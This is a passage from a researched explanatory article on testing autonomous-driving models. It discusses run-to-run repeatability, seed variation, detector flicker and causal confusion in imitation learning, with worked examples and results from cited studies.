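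The team restored determinism by recording Apollo's messages, working out which ones the planner had received, and feeding them to the planner alone. This reproduced the faulty plan in all 658 cases. Over all the recorded runs, it matched 224,888 of about 231,000 plans exactly, whereas an ordinary rerun matched about 1,100 on average. A developer can use such a replay to check that a new version no longer produces the faulty plan, but not that the new plan is safe, because the recording doesn't include how other road users would have reacted to it.

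For tests that need the full simulator, Chance and colleagues measure how far each road user's path deviates between repeated runs and take the largest value at any moment. Testers then decide how much deviation to accept. A centimetre is harmless in most tests, but half a metre could determine whether a car hits a pedestrian. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) suggests running each test in two simulators and trusting the results more when they agree. This should filter out random variation, but not a mistake that both simulators share.

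### Nearly identical inputs

Consecutive camera images are almost the same, yet a detector may find a pedestrian in one, miss her in the next and find her again in the third. Even a fully deterministic model can flicker in this way. If the detector reports a person whenever its score exceeds 0.50, then scores of 0.52, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.48 over four images mean that it reports the pedestrian in the first and third but not in the second and fourth, although the scores differ by at most 0.04.

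An engineer can measure flicker as the share of consecutive image pairs in which a detection flips, meaning it appears or disappears, while the person stays in view. Detectors with the same miss rate can have different flip rates. Over ten images, a detector that finds the person in every other image misses five and flips nine times. A detector that misses the first five images and finds the person in the last five flips only once. At SMIRK's ten images a second, this steadier detector detects the person half a second late, so a low flip rate alone does not show that a detector is safe.

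Software can suppress flicker by waiting for several detections in a row, but waiting for three instead of one takes 0.2 seconds longer at SMIRK's image rate. At its top speed of 70 km/h, the car travels nearly four metres in that time.

The whole vehicle can be just as sensitive to small changes. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) placed two parked cars in CARLA and narrowed the gap between them in 12 steps, from 3.64 metres to zero. The test car is 1.84 metres wide and needs 2.30 metres including mirrors and a safety margin. At each width, they estimated how often a driving model attempts the gap and how often it gets through without contact. The boundary for each behaviour is the width at which its probability crosses one half. Because a fixed seed does not reproduce a CARLA run, they treated each run as a random draw and reported an interval for each boundary.

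An abrupt change in behaviour between nearly identical scenes can be correct here, since a good driver goes through a gap of 2.4 metres and stops at one of 2.2. The check is whether the change happens at the right width and only once. TFv6, one of the learned models, stopped in all 12 runs where the gap was too narrow. PlanT 2.0 stopped in three of its 12, touched the parked cars in six and squeezed through in three. The path-prediction model that forecast a collision after a shift of less than five centimetres would fail the same check, because nothing in the scene justified a different prediction.

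### Retraining with another random seed

Training starts from random weights and goes through the examples in random order, so a different random seed produces a different model, even with the same data and settings.

*MOVER* (2026) gives results for one driving model trained with three seeds and tested on 220 CARLA routes each time. The driving scores were 89.5, 87.4 and 89.3, and the model succeeded on 172, 167 and 171 routes. The standard deviation of the scores is about 1.15 points, so the formula for r gives 3.2 points, which is a limit on reproducibility here because the seed changes. If a rival model scored two points higher after a single training run, its lead might be due to a lucky seed. However, three values give only a rough estimate, and part of the spread may come from CARLA, since the routes belong to the same benchmark that Osikowicz and colleagues found so unstable.

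Results from NAVSIM, a benchmark that always gives the same trained model the same score, support that suspicion. *CLOVER* (2026) reports a difference of less than 0.02 points between three seeds. Its models and scores differ from those in *MOVER*, so the comparison is only suggestive. *NativeDrive* (2026) also used NAVSIM and found that an addition to its training method raised the average score by 0.41 points, with a gain for each of three seeds. If the addition had no effect, there would still be a one in eight chance of a gain for all three seeds.

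Researchers have to repeat both the training and the test to separate the two sources of variation. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a suitable design, with three seeds for each configuration and nine evaluations of each trained model in CARLA. Differences among a model's nine evaluations come from the simulator, while differences among the three models' averages come mostly from training. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) found comparable variation between seeds and between repeated runs in MetaDrive. It advises researchers to try to reproduce averages over seeds, with their intervals, instead of any single training run.

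Careless use of seeds can also create variation unrelated to the model. *DriveDNA* (2026), a benchmark for identifying driving styles, at first used one seed to control both the training and the choice of test drives. It reports that one model's measured gain on a log-likelihood scale was 1.16, 0.05 and 0.67 for three seeds. With the test drives fixed, the gains for the same seeds were 0.07, 0.07 and 0.17. The choice of drives had caused most of the apparent instability and most of the apparent gain.

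Some papers test only one trained model, so they don't measure whether results repeat across training runs. *Auto-JEPA* (2026) acknowledges that its main scores come from a single trained model because the full evaluation requires substantial resources.

Two retrained models can have equal test scores without being interchangeable. Two detectors that each find 95 percent of pedestrians may disagree about anywhere from none to 10 percent of them, depending on how many of the same people they miss. If only one detector relies on the stripes of a crossing and every test image contains a crossing, the difference will not appear in their scores.

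Tests under new conditions can reveal such differences. *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) tests each retrained model on 60 drives in each of two simulated towns absent from its training. Its statistics treat the seed, rather than the drive, as the unit of analysis. Sixty drives by one model reveal a good deal about that model, but they are only one observation of what the training method produces.

A company releases one set of weights, so variation between training seeds does not make its cars unpredictable. But if retraining with a new seed changes 5 percent of detections, test results for the old version are a poor guide to the new one, even when the average score stays the same.

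### Consistently incorrect models

The main objection is that repeatability doesn't make a model correct. Kaushik Madala, a safety engineer at kVA by UL, raises it in the UL Solutions interview *SOTIF Analysis of Machine Learning Models in Autonomous vehicles*. He says people often regard machine-learning models as nondeterministic, but engineers can make them computationally deterministic by dealing with the sources of randomness. The output can still be wrong, in which case it is "consistently incorrect".

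Madala also mentions that engineers tend to assume pedestrians never cross a highway, which could produce such errors. About 18 percent of US pedestrian deaths happen on freeways and highways, and a detector trained without examples of people on highways might miss them there every time.

In the parked-car test, two of the models that Bulat and colleagues tested, SimLingo and BridgeDrive, drove into the obstruction in all 12 runs in which the corridor was too narrow, so their behaviour was perfectly repeatable. SimLingo's average driving score in those runs was 52.2, compared with 37.8 to 40.6 for the systems that stopped every time, because the score increases with progress along the route.

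The limiting case is a detector that never reports anyone. It gives identical outputs on every run and never flickers, and if every retrained copy also reports no one, the copies never disagree. It would score perfectly on repeatability at all four levels despite missing every pedestrian.

Madala is right, and his argument shows that repeatability alone cannot serve as a safety metric. He first asks whether a metric helps engineers judge if the vehicle will meet its acceptance criteria. Repeatability helps indirectly, because it determines how many runs engineers need to estimate a pass rate and how large a change in that rate must be before they should act on it. Likewise, engineers have to check that an explanation is stable before they rely on it.

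Consistent failures are also easier to deal with. Two cars might each fail in 10 percent of their encounters with pedestrians, one at random and the other whenever the sun is low. If the encounters are equally dangerous, the average harm is the same. But engineers can reproduce the second car's fault, keep the car off the road when the sun is low, and test a repair with far fewer runs. Until they find the fault, though, every car of the second type may fail on the same bright evening.

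Developers have to measure how much results vary between repeated runs before they interpret other results. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend running at least 30 scenarios ten times each before the main tests, which takes about 25 hours at five minutes a run. Amini and colleagues report that some researchers discard unstable scenarios. This is risky in a safety test because a scenario in which the car sometimes crashes may lie near the limit of what the car can handle, and discarding it removes a real failure from the record along with the noise.

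### Deliberate randomness

Engineers sometimes want variation in simulated tests. Osikowicz and colleagues give two examples, a simulated lidar that occasionally drops weak measurements, as a real one does, and background drivers who choose their actions with probabilities taken from real traffic. At NIST's 2022 workshop, participants wanted any safety test to include parameters for random events. If all these random choices come from a recorded seed and the rest of the simulator is deterministic, testers can vary the conditions and still rerun any failure exactly.

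Randomness inside a driving model can show how uncertain the model is. A diffusion model starts from random noise and turns it step by step into a path, so different noise can lead to different paths. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* estimates uncertainty from this variation. If nine of ten sampled paths brake for a shape at the roadside and one continues at full speed, the disagreement is a reason to slow down that would not be visible from a single path. Agreement is less informative because all ten paths can contain the same mistake.

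*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) goes further and argues that language models should not be forced to be deterministic at all, because variability is essential to how they work. A vehicle's behaviour can be both varied and repeatable. The car can generate ten different paths from a random seed and store that seed with its sensor data, and an engineer who reruns the log on the same hardware and software should get the same ten paths.

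## The view that learned relationships need a causal basis

Supporters of a causal basis worry about how even a repeatable model will behave when conditions change. The National Academies committee made the strongest demand in 2025, when it wrote that the goal in safety-critical systems is to guarantee that "all learned statistical relationships have a causal basis". It did not suggest that anyone can guarantee this yet. In its research agenda, the committee asked for practical ways to prevent models from learning non-causal relationships, or at least to detect when they do.

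The committee reasons that training rewards any cue that predicts the right answer. The National Academies describe deep networks as "lazy" because they learn only the features that the training task requires. A detector that has mostly seen people on crossings may therefore rely on the stripes to detect people.

Such a detector can fail when what the car meets on the road differs from the training data (a distribution shift), for example because the training data came from a simulator. A relationship with a causal basis should still hold after such a shift, since a person in the road is a reason to brake with or without stripes.

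A cue can justify caution without causing the danger. Careful drivers brake when a ball rolls into the road because the ball often comes from a child playing nearby. A crossing is also a sensible reason to expect people and slow down. The problem arises when the network relies on the crossing's stripes instead of detecting the person.

### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph is a diagram with a point for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Part of the graph for a driver who brakes for people might be:

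pedestrian ahead → driver brakes → brake light on the dashboard comes on

P(Y given X) is the share of cases with X in which Y also occurs, whatever the reason. P(Y given do(X)) is the probability of Y when somebody sets X from outside. In a causal graph, setting a variable deletes every arrow that points into it, because its usual causes no longer control it, and leaves the other arrows in place. If a mechanic wires the brake light to a switch, the arrow from braking to the light disappears, and the light no longer indicates whether the driver is braking.

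De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, used a dashboard light to explain how a driving model can go wrong. Suppose a developer records 1,000 frames of a person driving, with the dashboard in view (the counts are invented):

| | Light on | Light off | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver brakes | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Driver does not brake | 5 | 795 | 800 |
| Total | 195 | 805 | 1,000 |

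A model that brakes exactly when the light is on matches the driver in 190 + 795 = 985 of the 1,000 frames, or 98.5 percent. P(brake given light) is 190/195, or about 0.97. But P(brake given do(light)) is 0.2, because switching on the light has no effect on the driver, who still brakes in 200 of the 1,000 frames.

On the road, the model has to start braking by itself. The light is off because the car is not braking, so the model does not brake and the light stays off, even when a pedestrian is in front of the car.

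The model's few errors on the recording can be the ones that matter most. If the driver braked ten times and the lamp came on one frame late each time, the lamp was still off in the ten frames when braking began, and the model gets all ten wrong. A rival model that uses the view of the road but is wrong on 30 frames would score 97 percent and rank lower.

### The first experiments on causal confusion

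The light-copying model suffers from causal confusion, in which a model trained to imitate an expert relies on something that accompanies the right action but does not cause it. De Haan and colleagues produced causal confusion in five simple tasks: getting a toy car up a hill (MountainCar), making a simulated robot hop (Hopper), and playing three Atari games. For each task they trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, but one version also received the expert's previous action, which appeared in the Atari games as a small number on the screen. The previous action tends to resemble the current one, so a network can rely on it much as the light-copying model relies on the brake light.

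The versions with and without the extra information both predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on demonstrations held back from training. When the two versions were run on the task itself, the one with the extra information either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the other or never did. In Pong, it predicted the expert's actions better but played worse.

De Haan and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, in which researchers trained a driving model with and without information about the car's recent path.

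| Measure | With recent path | Without recent path |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recorded driving (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The model with more information predicted better but drove worse on all three driving measures, which is the typical symptom of causal confusion. The collision counts alone would be weak evidence because their error margins are wide.

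### Cars that stay stopped

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) described the "inertia problem" in the CARLA simulator. If a driver waits 30 seconds at a red light while a camera records ten frames a second, the car stands still and the driver does nothing in 299 of the 300 frames. The driver accelerates only in the last one. A model that stays put whenever the car's speed is zero is right 299 times, but it never moves again after it stops.

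Codevilla and colleagues trained models on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of demonstrations and counted the test drives that failed because the car stood still for at least the last eight seconds without trying to accelerate. The share of such failures rose with the amount of training data, so more driving of the same kind had not weakened the misleading correlation. Ten hours gave the best results in most scenarios.

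Codevilla and colleagues kept the speed input because a model needs the car's speed to determine when to brake. They also trained the network to predict speed from the camera image, so that it would learn to use visible signs such as a clear road or a green light. In a new town with new weather, this raised the success rate from 66 to 90 percent on empty streets and from 13 to 24 percent in dense traffic. Some cars still got stuck, and they called the method "not a final solution".

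### The problem in 2026

Causal confusion persists in driving models, although the models have changed a great deal since 2019. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, review the known cases in driving and robotics and call them "a standing hazard of imitation learning". Apart from the expensive remedy of consulting an expert during training, each case has needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that a fix for one case works for another. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) also describes reliance on such shortcuts as an open challenge for end-to-end driving. In *CausalDriveBench* (2026), which tests driving models on causal questions about real scenes, the best of 13 models answered 70.6 percent of the questions correctly and four did worse than chance.

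Researchers also disagree about the diagnosis. Guo and colleagues note that some earlier work attributed the problem instead to covariate shift, in which a model's actions take it into situations that the expert's recordings hardly contain. Both explanations fit the brake-light model, which ends up close to a pedestrian with the lamp off. If unfamiliar situations are the whole problem, enough recordings of them will solve it, and the developer doesn't have to show what causes what. If the problem is causal confusion, new recordings help only when they break the misleading link, which the extra hours in Codevilla and colleagues' experiment did not do.

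### Removing the cue or breaking the correlation

The simplest remedy is to hide the misleading cue, for example by masking the dashboard. This works when developers know which cue is misleading and the model can work without it.

Guo and colleagues used this remedy for robot arms. They trained a small network to correct a large model's movements, using examples of a human operator taking over. If the small network also receives the large model's planned movement, the best solution to its training task is to cancel that movement and imitate the operator from scratch. They proved that no amount of data changes this, so they withheld the input. Success at plugging in a connector rose from 10.0 to 53.3 percent after two hours of human corrections. This gain is measured against the uncorrected robot, so it does not show how much withholding the input helped.

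Where the model needs the input, developers can change the data instead. The National Academies suggest replacing image backgrounds or randomly altering irrelevant inputs to break accidental correlations before training. In the brake-light example, an engineer could edit the 1,000 images so that the lamp is on in a random half, and keep the driver's real actions as the correct answers. The lamp would then be on in about 100 of the 200 braking frames and 400 of the other 800. P(brake given light) falls to 100/500, or 0.2, which equals P(brake given do(light)) because the engineer has intervened on the data. A model that copied the light would now be right only half the time. For a pedestrian detector, developers could similarly add images of people on plain asphalt and of empty crossings.

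As the committee points out, this works only for correlations that somebody has anticipated. A brake light is easy to think of, but a detector might also rely on something less obvious, such as the long shadows in footage that the test team always recorded in the morning.

Other methods look for misleading cues automatically, by training on data from several environments and keeping only the relationships that hold in all of them. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) points out that these methods fail when the misleading cue is present in every environment. If pedestrians cross at stripes in all the cities in the data, the stripes look like as reliable a cue as the pedestrians themselves. The paper also compared several criteria for deciding which road users a planner should ignore. Some made the planner's output more stable only by hiding road users who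 mattered, so a planner with stable output may still be ignoring a cyclist in its path.

### Asking an expert and experimenting during training

Developers can avoid having to guess the cue by letting the partly trained model drive. In DAgger, an expert gives the right action for each situation the model gets into, and the developers add these answers to the training data. Suppose they add 200 frames in which the car approaches a pedestrian with the brake light off and the expert says "brake". Copying the light now gives the right action in only 985 of 1,200 frames, or 82 percent, so training favours a better cue. Guo and colleagues call this remedy general but expensive.

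De Haan and colleagues tried to reduce the work needed to find which inputs matter. They trained a single network to act under any assumption about which inputs matter, by hiding random sets of inputs during training. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ possible sets, or over a billion for the 30 inputs they used in Pong, so they did not test every set. They let the network play with different inputs hidden and used regression to estimate how much each input contributed to the score. In MountainCar and Hopper this identified the true causes after tens of attempts, and in Pong it kept the ball and paddles and discarded the number on the screen.

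A version that asked an expert instead of using the score outperformed DAgger in MountainCar and Hopper with far fewer questions. DAgger needed hundreds of questions in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper to do as well. But asking the expert did not work in the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested their solution only in fairly simple, synthetic settings.

Experiments of this kind are hard to do with cars. Nobody can let a half-trained model drive on public roads to find out which assumption leads to a crash. De Haan and colleagues note that it may not be possible to put a human driver in the dangerous situations such a model gets into. The National Academies raise the same difficulty, since methods for learning causally sound representations often need controlled interventions. A simulator avoids the danger but brings back the risk of a shift between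 simulated and real roads.

Two other approaches need less interaction, but each has a restriction. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) presents a method that learns from recordings alone, but it requires knowing in advance that the misleading cue is the previous action. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) varied only the starting state of each run and didn't need to question an expert. They proved that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides an input that influences the expert, and they demonstrated it on two small control problems, CartPole and Reacher.

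### Subtracting the influence of context

In *CausalVAD*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) build causal theory into the training of an end-to-end driving model. They focus on confounders, common causes that create a correlation between two other variables.

Suppose a fifth of all frames come from a city centre, where the driver brakes in 50 percent of frames, compared with 5 percent elsewhere. Parked delivery vans appear in 80 percent of city-centre frames and 10 percent of the others, but have no effect on braking. In 1,000 frames, 240 contain a van and the driver brakes in 84 of those, so P(brake given van) is 0.35. Without a van, the figure is 0.07. A model could easily learn to brake for vans. The "backdoor adjustment" formula removes the confounder Z, here the location:

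P(Y given do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(Y given X = x, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

It weights the probability of braking in each location by how common the location is overall, instead of how common it is among frames with a van. The result is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.14 both with and without a van, so the vans make no difference to the probability of braking.

Real driving data does not record every confounder, so Tang and colleagues run an existing model, VAD-tiny, over the training data and sort its internal features into 19 clusters that stand for typical contexts. While the new model trains, added modules estimate how much of each feature the context alone would predict, and subtract part of it. Tang and colleagues call this an approximation of backdoor adjustment, not a proof that the causal effect can be identified. A cluster might also represent something that should influence the plan. A learned control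 limits how much the modules subtract, but it is not guaranteed to keep the information the plan needs.

They tested the result on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, and on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark of 220 routes in CARLA. The Bench2Drive driving score rises with progress along the route and falls with violations.

| Test | VAD-tiny | CausalVAD |
|---|---|---|
| Collision rate of planned paths, nuScenes | 0.44% | 0.11% |
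| Average path error, nuScenes | 0.74 m | 0.54 m |
| Average path error with the speed input set to zero | 6.94 m | 4.80 m |
| Driving score, Bench2Drive | 42.73 | 49.83 |
| Driving score with the speed input set to zero | 12.09 | 18.05 |

CausalVAD is better in every row. Tang and colleagues conclude from the false-speed results that it relies less on the car's own motion as a shortcut, but these results are less convincing in relative terms. Setting the speed to zero makes the path error about nine times as large for both models. The driving score falls by 72 percent for VAD-tiny and 64 percent for CausalVAD. A false speed of 100 metres per second separates the models more clearly, with errors of 18.31 metres for VAD-tiny and 6.01 metres for CausalVAD.

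Speed is also a legitimate reason to brake earlier or later, so even a model without causal confusion should do worse when given a false speed. The test therefore does not distinguish proper use of speed from improper use.

### Replacing part of the demonstration

Another approach is to change what the model imitates. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision*, argue that much causal confusion comes from the demonstrations. An expert's path contains small deviations, due to driving style or imprecise steering, that nothing in the scene explains. A network trained to reproduce these deviations may link them to something irrelevant.

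They therefore take part of the training target from the model's perception of the road. The model learns to choose a lane, and wherever the expert's path runs close to that lane's centre line, the centre line replaces the expert's path as the target. A further penalty applies when the planned path overlaps the predicted position of another road user.

The trained model had a driving score of 78.08 on Bench2Drive and succeeded on 107 of the 220 routes (48.64 percent). VAD-Base, the comparison model, scored 42.35 and succeeded on 33 routes (15 percent). Later models, including the one in *MOVER*, have succeeded on far more routes.

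Huang and colleagues also added the changes one at a time and tested each version on merging and overtaking:

| Training signals | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Imitation of the expert's path only | 14.89% |
| With centre lines | 25.35% |
| With centre lines and lane choice | 34.10% |
| With centre lines, lane choice and the overlap penalty | 54.17% |
| The three new signals without imitation | 33.40% |

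The version without imitation deviated from the expert's path by 2.89 metres on average, against 0.87 for the version with imitation only, yet it succeeded more than twice as often. Closeness to an expert's path is evidently a poor measure of driving ability. The full method scored worse than VAD-Base for comfort on Bench2Drive (12.37 against 46.01), and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that inaccurate perception could impair its plans.

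*CausalDrive* (2026) also splits the expert's path into the driver's basic intention and the driver's style, and trains the model on each separately. This should keep the model from learning a false causal link between the scene and the driver's habits.

### Whether a better driving score shows that a model learned causes

Huang and colleagues attribute their gains mainly to better causal reasoning. A simpler explanation is that the new training signals directly reward keeping to a lane and avoiding other vehicles, and the benchmark rewards much the same things. A model could improve at both and still rely on misleading cues. Their main experiments compare scores and do not test whether the plan changes when, for example, a vehicle disappears from the scene.

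Some kinds of causal confusion do lower a closed-loop score. The brake-light model would fail the first time a pedestrian stepped out, because the light would never come on. AD-MLP, which plans from the car's own motion without using cameras, completed none of the Bench2Drive routes in Huang and colleagues' comparison. Such models can look competitive on recorded data, as Song and colleagues' version without cameras did, but in closed-loop driving the model's own actions break the correlation it relies on.

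Other correlations persist however well or badly the model drives. If every simulated pedestrian steps out at a crossing, a model that brakes for the stripes rather than for the pedestrian will pass every test, and testing it on more routes of the same kind will not reveal the fault. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* similarly concludes that standard driving metrics do not show whether the better closed-loop results of driving models that use language come from causal reasoning or from shortcuts.

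A score of 78.08 therefore shows that a model drives better on those 220 routes, but not why. To find out why, researchers have to change one possible cause at a time in the finished model's input. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) does this by removing pedestrians from real camera images and checking whether the planned path changes.

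## Why causality is hard to establish for a learned model

People who ask about causality in a driving model may want to know whether the model's plan depends on a feature of the scene, whether that feature has a causal link to the right action in the world, or whether a component caused a particular crash. Removing pedestrians from the model's camera images shows only whether its plan depends on them.

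Different causal questions about the same detector can have different answers. If engineers erase the stripes of a crossing from test images and the detector misses more people, its output depends on the stripes. But the stripes don't cause people to be in the road. And if the car later hits a man on a crossing with clear stripes, the detector's dependence on stripes probably did not cause that crash.

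The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged causal questions in a hierarchy, which *CausalDriveBench* uses to sort its test questions. The lowest level concerns association, such as what else is usually true when a car drives through a junction. The next concerns intervention, such as what the car would do if the light turned red. The highest concerns counterfactuals about a past event, such as whether a car that drove through would have done so if the light had been red. Questions at one level generally cannot be answered with data from a lower level, however much there is. Recorded driving supplies associations. Engineers can intervene freely on a copy of the software but rarely on real traffic, and they can revisit a past crash only through a reconstruction.

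### Whether the output depends on a feature

A learned component is a program, so engineers can run it on a scene, change one feature of the scene and run it again. If the component is deterministic, any difference in the output comes from that change. Hidden common causes can't mislead the engineers, because the engineers decide when the feature is present.

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, removed one object at a time from more than 80,000 simulated scenes and recorded how the plans of PlanT 2.0 changed. They gave each object a relevance score:

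R = max(change in planned speed / 2.0 m/s, average shift of planned path / 1.5 m)

An object counts as relevant if R is above 1. Listing the same objects in a different order changes the model's plan slightly, and 99 percent of those changes were below 2.0 m/s for speed and 1.5 metres for the path. These two values are the noise floors used as divisors in R. They make the test so strict that a cyclist who makes the car plan to drive 5 km/h slower on the same path counts as irrelevant, because the speed divisor of 2.0 m/s is 7.2 km/h.

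Lusvarghi and Gozalvez used these results to check the common shortcut of treating high attention as a sign that an object influenced the decision. PlanT 2.0 is a transformer, a type of network whose "attention" weights control how much information each part of the input passes to each part of the output. The table shows how well attention, summed over the whole network, picked out the relevant objects.

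| Road | Share found when one object was relevant | Share found when two were relevant | Share of picks that were relevant when the method picked one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single lane, straight | 98.3% | — | 27.9% |
| Several lanes, straight | 90.5% | 48.6% | 25.1% |
| Single lane, intersection | 85.5% | 48.1% | 52.0% |
| Several lanes, intersection | 85.3% | 47.6% | 50.9% |

The last column uses a different cut-off from the other two, and each cut-off favours its own measure, so no single setting performs this well on both. Attention tended to be highest on the vehicle directly ahead, perhaps because PlanT 2.0 learned from an expert program that adjusts its speed to that vehicle. In one scene, it was high on a car leaving the intersection but not on another crossing the test car's path. There is little reason to accept attention as a proxy in offline safety tests, since removing each of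 20 objects in turn takes only 21 runs.

Removing objects one at a time can also mislead. Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo (2026), in *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis*, describe a car waiting to turn left at a T-junction while two vehicles approach. If an engineer removes either vehicle, the car still waits for the other, so neither seems to matter. They therefore start with an empty junction and add one vehicle at a time, which shows that each is enough to make the car stop.

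Adding objects fails in the opposite situation, so engineers need both tests. Suppose two slow vehicles block both lanes of a road. The one in the next lane changes nothing by itself, because the car can stay in its own lane, but in the full scene it prevents the car from overtaking.

Even a correct finding that an object has no effect on the car's plan is easy to misread. In Lusvarghi and colleagues' simulation, a vehicle that stopped at the junction to give way had no effect on the plan, although human annotators had labelled such a vehicle as relevant in an earlier dataset. They see this as a weakness of human labels, but the label makes sense for a safety assessment because the vehicle could still pull out. *CausalDriveBench* calls an object "dormant" if it does not constrain the car now but one realistic move within half a second would change that. Deleting a dormant pedestrian at the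 kerb may leave the plan unchanged whether or not the model detected her, so moving her into the road is a more informative test.

### Edits that change several things at once

PlanT 2.0 receives a list of objects, so an engineer can delete one without altering the others. Camera images are harder to edit. To remove a pedestrian from a crossing, the engineer has to paint in the road behind her, and may leave her shadow or the cars that had stopped for her. If the model still brakes, it may be responding to those cars, and the test would wrongly suggest that it ignores pedestrians. If the engineer deletes the cars as well, either deletion could explain a change in the model's plan.

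An edited image can also look unlike anything in the training data, as when some heat-map tests cover parts of the image with black squares. One control is to make the same kind of edit where it should not matter, such as erasing a litter bin the same size as the object being tested. If that changes the output just as often, the model is responding to the editing.

Engineers can avoid some of these problems by changing how a simulated road user behaves. *CounterScene* (2026) creates crashes for testing by altering one vehicle and letting the rest of the scene develop naturally. In a merging example, it identifies the vehicle that gave way and removes that vehicle's safety margin, so the vehicle pulls out in front of the test car. In a rear-end example, the methods it was compared with either kept the safe gap or made the vehicle veer off course. A model's response to a vehicle that veers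 off course for no reason is poor evidence of how it would respond to an impatient driver.

### Masking the cause of an accident

The November 2026 study *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* used edited videos to test whether models that write about causes also respond to them. The researchers trained two versions of each of five open vision-language models, which had 1 to 7 billion parameters. They used dashcam videos of accidents and normal driving, with 6,661 for training and 1,344 for testing. Both versions describe the scene and then choose whether to stop, slow down or keep going. Before choosing, one version also writes and answers a counterfactual question, such as what would have happened if a pedestrian had obeyed the signal.

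The researchers then masked part of the video in the frames before the collision and counted how often the decision changed. The table gives results for the versions that write counterfactuals, before any reinforcement learning.

| Model | Cause of the accident masked | Irrelevant object masked | Random background masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-1B | 49.4% | 49.8% | 50.8% |
| InternVL2-2B | 45.1% | 40.4% | 41.6% |
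| InternVL2.5-1B | 38.2% | 37.3% | 36.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 52.4% | 54.6% | 51.9% |
| VideoLLaMA2-7B | 50.8% | 51.9% | 51.3% |

People who did the same task changed their decisions mainly when the cause was missing, but the models did not. The study covered 16 model versions, some without counterfactuals and some with reinforcement learning. In every version, masking the cause changed at most 5 percentage points more decisions than masking an irrelevant object.

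Hiding a random patch of background also changed between a third and a half of the decisions. The three conditions did not include a second run on the unedited video, so some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs if the models sample their answers. That variation would make the masking test less sensitive, but it would also mean the decisions were unstable.

Writing counterfactuals mostly made the models more cautious. Qwen2.5-VL-3B chose correctly in 46 percent of the videos where it should have stopped, up from 22 percent, but its accuracy fell from 59 to 45 percent in videos where it should have kept going. In normal driving videos, it stopped or slowed down unnecessarily 69 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for the version without counterfactuals. Someone who tested it only on emergencies would mistake this caution for a better ability to recognise danger.

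A model can improve its driving score by steering more cautiously. In a further test on 5,119 ordinary driving samples, counterfactual training reduced the share of planned paths that moved at least 0.3 metres sideways, from 8.9 to 3.1 percent. Most of the recorded driving was straight, so steering less can lower a model's average error without making it any better at identifying causes.

Another AI model wrote the study's labels, and a human check of 100 videos found major errors or invented objects in 14. The five models are also small and general-purpose, so larger models or ones built for driving might do better. Despite these weaknesses, the results are a good reason to edit a model's input instead of relying on what it writes about causes.

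### What recorded driving leaves open

Editing the input shows what a model depends on. Whether it should depend on that feature is a question about the world, and recordings often can't answer it because different causal graphs fit the same data. Suppose cars pass a bus stop 1,000 times (the counts are invented):

| | Driver slows | Driver does not slow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus at the stop | 160 | 40 | 200 |
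| No bus | 40 | 760 | 800 |

One graph that fits is:

bus at the stop → driver slows

Perhaps drivers worry that someone will step out from behind the bus. In another graph, the end of the school day has two separate effects:

school ends → bus at the stop

school ends → children near the road → driver slows

If the bus always comes when school ends, both graphs produce the same table, and P(slow given bus) is 160/200, or 0.8, in both. They give different predictions for what happens if somebody parks a bus there at a random time. P(slow given do(bus)) is still 0.8 in the first graph, but in the second the bus has no effect on whether drivers slow, so the probability is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.2.

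The difference matters for safety because a model that slows only for buses may drive too fast past the children on a day when the bus is late. Another million passes would make the figure of 0.8 more precise without showing which graph is right. To tell the graphs apart, engineers need recordings that include the children, or enough days when the bus and the children came at different times.

Recordings omit some of the relevant variables. A driver may slow near a parked van because she intends to turn into the driveway behind it, and the cameras capture the van but not her intention. *CausalDriveBench* acknowledges that recorded data cannot show what a human driver would have done in a changed scene. Its developers therefore generated 1,177 alternative paths, discarded 177 that led to a collision or left the lanes, and used the remaining 1,000 as reference answers. These paths are physically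 possible, but a real driver might have chosen differently.

The National Academies committee considers the theory of causality mature, but the experiments that could settle many of these questions are often too dangerous to run. Researchers cannot send children into the road at random times to see which drivers slow down. On a test track, engineers can vary when a dummy steps out, but this shows only how the car responds to the dummy, not when real people cross. In a simulator, they can vary everything, but the pedestrians behave as programmed, so the experiment recovers the causal links that the programmers put in.

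### Pixels and pedestrians

A causal graph needs variables such as "pedestrian" and "bus", but a camera records only pixels. A colour image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels contains about 6.2 million numbers, and none of them alone makes a driver brake. Something, usually another network, first has to turn the pixels into variables. If one of that network's internal features represents both a person and the stripes of a crossing, an engineer who changes the feature changes both and can't tell which one mattered. PlanT 2.0 avoids this problem because its input is already a list of objects, but in a real car a learned detector has to produce that list.

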